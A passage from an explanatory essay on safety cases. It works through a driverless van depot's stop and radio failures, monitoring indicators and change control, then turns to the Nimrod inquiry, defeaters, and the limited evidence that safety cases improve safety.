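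In an open lane, the van's own sensors can still stop it before it hits the driver, because 7.5 metres is enough to stop from 10 mph. If she steps out from between two parked vans 4 metres ahead, the moving van needs 4.7 metres to stop and hits her at about 4.5 mph. The depot's fixed sensors may have detected her behind the parked vans, but the server had no way to warn the moving van. The van's braking is independent of the server, as the study requires, but it is least effective around blind corners, where a warning from the server would be most useful.

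Neither a colleague who sees the danger and presses a button nor the operator at the dashboard can stop the van. Intermittent contact could be worse than none, because if one message gets through every two seconds, the 3-second timer never runs out. The van then keeps driving on old information, and most stop orders don't arrive.

| Claim | Result | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Holds in an open lane, fails beside parked vans and for the buttons | Braking tests with a half-hidden person and the radio off |
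| Recovery and repair | Uncertain, because the dashboard shows old positions and other vans may still be moving | A light on each van that shows from a distance whether autonomy is off |
| Restart | Fails if the server sends a new path when contact returns and the van sets off beside her | A test that the stop stays latched after contact returns |
| Notice | Fails, because nothing warns her | A drill with someone who has no app |

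The top claim's context also no longer holds, because the study's low grades at low speed depend on restricted access to the lanes, and the propped-open gate removed that restriction. The study gives no grades for slow vans among people who can walk anywhere, so the operator can't look up which requirements now apply.

### What must change before restart

The supervisor first has to stop every van, get the driver out, walk the lanes and close the gate. Someone also has to save the server's data, but the server keeps only the last ten seconds and will probably have overwritten the record of the failure by then. The depot therefore needs a longer log that locks after a stop.

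The operator doesn't have to hurry to restart driverless work, because drivers can move the vans themselves, as they did before automation. It should restart only after it has found out why the access point failed and made four changes.

1. The server sends permission to move with every path message, and a van brakes if no permission arrives for 0.5 seconds. A button works by withdrawing permission, so pressing it and losing contact have the same effect.
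2. A van that stops for lack of permission stays latched until the supervisor resets it, and after an outage the server scans the yard again before it plans any path.
3. Vans pass parked vehicles at no more than 5 mph, at which they can stop in 1.5 metres.
4. The siren sounds when any van loses contact, and an alarm sounds when a gate stays open.

The shorter limit will cause some unnecessary stops. If each message had an independent 1% chance of loss, a van would lose five in a row about once in 30 years of continuous driving. But a lorry parked in front of an antenna can block every message, so the operator should measure real gaps during a week of manual driving before it relies on that figure. The safety engineer then has to repeat the staged stops, because the earlier ones tested a different system.

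### Keeping the case current

The operator can attach an indicator to each claim and decide beforehand which reading triggers a review.

| Indicator | Claim it tests | Trigger for review |
|---|---|---|
| Radio gaps longer than 0.3 seconds | Stopping | More than one per van per day |
| People near a van whom the fixed sensors detect and the van's sensors miss | Stopping | More than 1 in 100 |
| People on foot in the lanes | Context of the top claim | Any |
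| Time to clear a stopped van | Recovery and repair | Over 10 minutes |
| Vans away from their recorded position at restart | Restart | Any beyond 0.3 metres |
| Time until the alarm sounds | Notice | Over 2 seconds |

A new van model, a resurfaced yard, a change in shift patterns or an accident at another depot with the same software should each prompt a review, even if no measurement has triggered one.

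In 2015, Ewen Denney, Ibrahim Habli and Ganesh Pai proposed "dynamic safety cases", in which monitoring data prompt changes to the argument. In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024), Denney and Pai extend the idea to measuring how much the risk has changed. They want to detect practical drift, in which people relax one safeguard after another to get more work done, and the absence of accidents hides the growing risk.

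In an illustrative example, a neural network steers an aircraft along a runway, and a safeguard is meant to disengage the network when it goes wrong. The safeguard worked in 24 of 32 tests. To clear the runway faster, the operator lets the network stay engaged for longer, and the safeguard then fails in 4 of 10 runs. The estimated chance of running off the side of the runway rises by half, from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000, but the risk category stays "low", so someone who checked only the category would miss the increase. The indicator that tracks safeguard failures would trip, because it allows only two in ten. When the operator also relaxes the emergency braking, the estimate reaches 24 in 100,000, or 15 times the original, possibly without a single accident having occurred.

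To reduce unnecessary stops, a depot manager might raise the radio limit from 0.5 seconds to 1, and later to 1.5. Denney and Pai advise against changing the measurement when the safeguard changes. The depot should therefore keep counting every failure to stop within the original limit, so that the relaxation shows up in the data.

Most runtime monitoring reports only whether a system has violated a constraint, without a level of confidence, as *CUBICS* (2026) points out. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, give each claim three numbers that add up to 1, for belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With r successes and s failures, they are

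belief = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief = s/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2)

Their simulated car found 2,334 traffic cones in tests and missed 106, which gives a belief of about 0.96, a disbelief of 0.04 and very little uncertainty. They then add some uncertainty because the test data may be poor. In operation, each period without a violation raises belief a little, while a violation immediately moves some belief to disbelief.

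With an ordinary statistical update, one violation after 10,000 clean periods lowers the estimated success rate only from 99.99% to 99.98%. The sharper penalty gets engineers' attention, but the result is no longer a straightforward probability, so an operator should use it as an alarm and not as a measure of risk. The simulator also had the position of every cone, whereas a real vehicle has no record of what its sensors miss. Misses are easier to find in a depot than on a public road, because the depot's fixed sensors and the vans' own sensors cover the same people, and disagreements between them reveal some of the misses.

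Maintaining a safety case takes a lot of work. Cârlan, Gallina and Soima (2021), in *Safety Case Maintenance*, found that standards recommend keeping safety cases up to date but give no specific guidance on how, and that companies still did it by hand, which was expensive and prone to error. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists an overload of real-time evidence and a lack of common standards and automation among the remaining obstacles. A spreadsheet and a monthly meeting are enough for a depot with six indicators and one supervisor, but probably not for a company with 200 depots.

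### Changing the software

Suppose the supplier offers an update that makes the vans' planned paths smoother. The templates by Bloomfield and colleagues divide the argument for a change into three claims: that the agreed change is adequate, that engineers have implemented and deployed it correctly, and that the infrastructure for making changes is sound. At the depot, the safety engineer would approve the change, because the approver shouldn't be the person who needs the vans moving by morning. The supplier would provide test results, and the supervisor would read the installed version from the server and every van.

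Wagner and Carlan want tools that automatically trace each change to the parts of the safety case it affects. Smoother paths may mean later braking, so this update affects the stopping claim, and the 300 staged stops no longer settle it. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss the same problem and recommend asking how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. One measure of the weight of evidence e for a claim c is

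(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

The old version's test results are equally probable whether or not the new version brakes properly, so their weight is zero. If the new version itself passes 59 stops in a row, the weight is about 0.9 out of a maximum of 1. A sound version would pass them all about 98% of the time, allowing for faults in the test equipment, while a version that fails one stop in 20 would do so about 5% of the time. Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer rough grades such as "low" and "high" to numbers, but comparing the two probabilities is useful either way. If the supplier can show that the update doesn't affect braking or anything it depends on, the old tests regain much of their value.

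### The Nimrod safety case

The depot's safety case could meet every formal requirement and still be worthless if its writers assumed from the start that the depot was safe. This is the main criticism of safety cases, and the best-known example is the safety case for a British military aircraft.

On 2 September 2006, fuel ignited on a hot pipe inside RAF Nimrod XV230 over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The fuel had most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling, with the valve and the pipe both working as designed. The aircraft's manufacturer had completed a safety case by 2005. The *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, guidance from the Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military flying, describes how that safety case differed from the aircraft.

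| In the safety case | On the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the area | The area had neither |
| The hot pipe was in use only when the engines started | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight |
| Insulation covered the pipe | The insulation had gaps and was in poor condition in places |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | By 2006 there was about one leak a fortnight |

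The Nimrod's manufacturer left 40% of the hazards in the aircraft's safety case open. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that officials signed off the safety case during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft did not help write it, and few knew it existed. Everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown for 30 years.

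Haddon-Cave called such documents "self-fulfilling prophesies". He wanted the armed forces to rename them "risk cases", write them in-house, and give operators and maintainers a major role. He also warned that authors using goal structuring notation may work backwards from the diagram's top goal, which is usually that the system is safe. He still considers safety cases invaluable when people use them properly.

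A depot's safety case could easily repeat the Nimrod's error of relying on a safeguard that doesn't exist, for example by listing the emergency-stop buttons as protection against lost radio contact.

### Replies to the criticism

One response is to have independent people challenge the safety case. The Military Aviation Authority argues that a safety case regime needs people skilled at criticising safety cases as well as people skilled at writing them, and that the writers get most of the attention. But the Nimrod's safety case had independent scrutiny, and that failed too. Reviewers who only compare documents can miss what they would see by visiting the aircraft. At the depot, an independent reviewer should disconnect the radio, press a button and watch what the van does.

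Bloomfield and Rushby recommend writing down defeaters, which are specific doubts about the argument, and building a countercase that argues the system is unsafe. The people writing the safety case can look for defeaters at every step, while outside reviewers usually come in periodically and late. Bloomfield and Rushby accept a conclusion only when no remaining credible doubt would change it and someone has examined and accepted the minor doubts that are left.

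Listing defeaters is better than listing only reasons the depot is safe, but writers who believe the conclusion may include only the doubts they can answer. Counting resolved defeaters doesn't solve this problem. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a method that reports resolved defeaters as a share of the total but doesn't define how much confidence each one adds. A depot that has resolved nine of ten may still be unsafe if the tenth is that the stop buttons don't work. Mechanics and drivers should propose some of the defeaters, because they know where people actually walk.

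Operational data can show that a conclusion is wrong, whatever its authors believe. One leak a fortnight is 26 a year. If the Nimrod's figure of one leak per million flying hours applied to a whole aircraft, the fleet would have needed to fly 26 million hours a year to have that many leaks. An indicator for leaks would have exposed the error long before the fire. The 30 years of flying that made everyone complacent were also operational data, but leaks were much more informative than fires because they happened often enough to count. An operator should therefore choose indicators close to the causes of an accident.

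### Whether safety cases improve safety

There is little direct evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. Sujan et al. (2016) reviewed the use of safety cases across industries. They report criticism that poor practice encouraged a "tick-box" approach, and cite studies that found a lack of evidence that safety cases are an effective tool for regulators.

The THIS Institute's *What can safety cases offer for patient safety* describes an evaluation of the first documented attempt to use safety cases for patients' routes through hospital care. Nine British hospitals took part in the programme between 2011 and 2016. The hospital teams also learned a structured method for finding risks, so even a clear improvement in safety would have been hard to attribute to the safety cases.

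Britain required safety cases for offshore installations after the Piper Alpha oil platform fire killed 167 people in 1988. Comparing accident rates before and after the requirement would not isolate its effect, because equipment, inspection and attitudes may also have changed.

A controlled comparison of depots with and without safety cases would have to be very large. Suppose a depot without a safety case has one serious accident in 100 years, and a safety case halves that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 5,000 years of operation in each group, or 500 depots per group for a decade. Many other safety practices lack this kind of evidence for the same reason, so its absence is no reason to prefer an alternative that hasn't been tested either.

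Researchers could more easily test whether safety cases help people find faults. They could give two groups of engineers the same depot design, one as a structured argument with defeaters and the other as ordinary technical documents, and count how many in each group notice the wrong 3-second calculation, the shared radio link and the outdated record after a power cut. If clearly more engineers in the first group noticed them, that would support the idea that safety cases might prevent accidents by helping people find faults. It wouldn't show that operators then correct the faults, and they may not, as with the hazards left open on the Nimrod.
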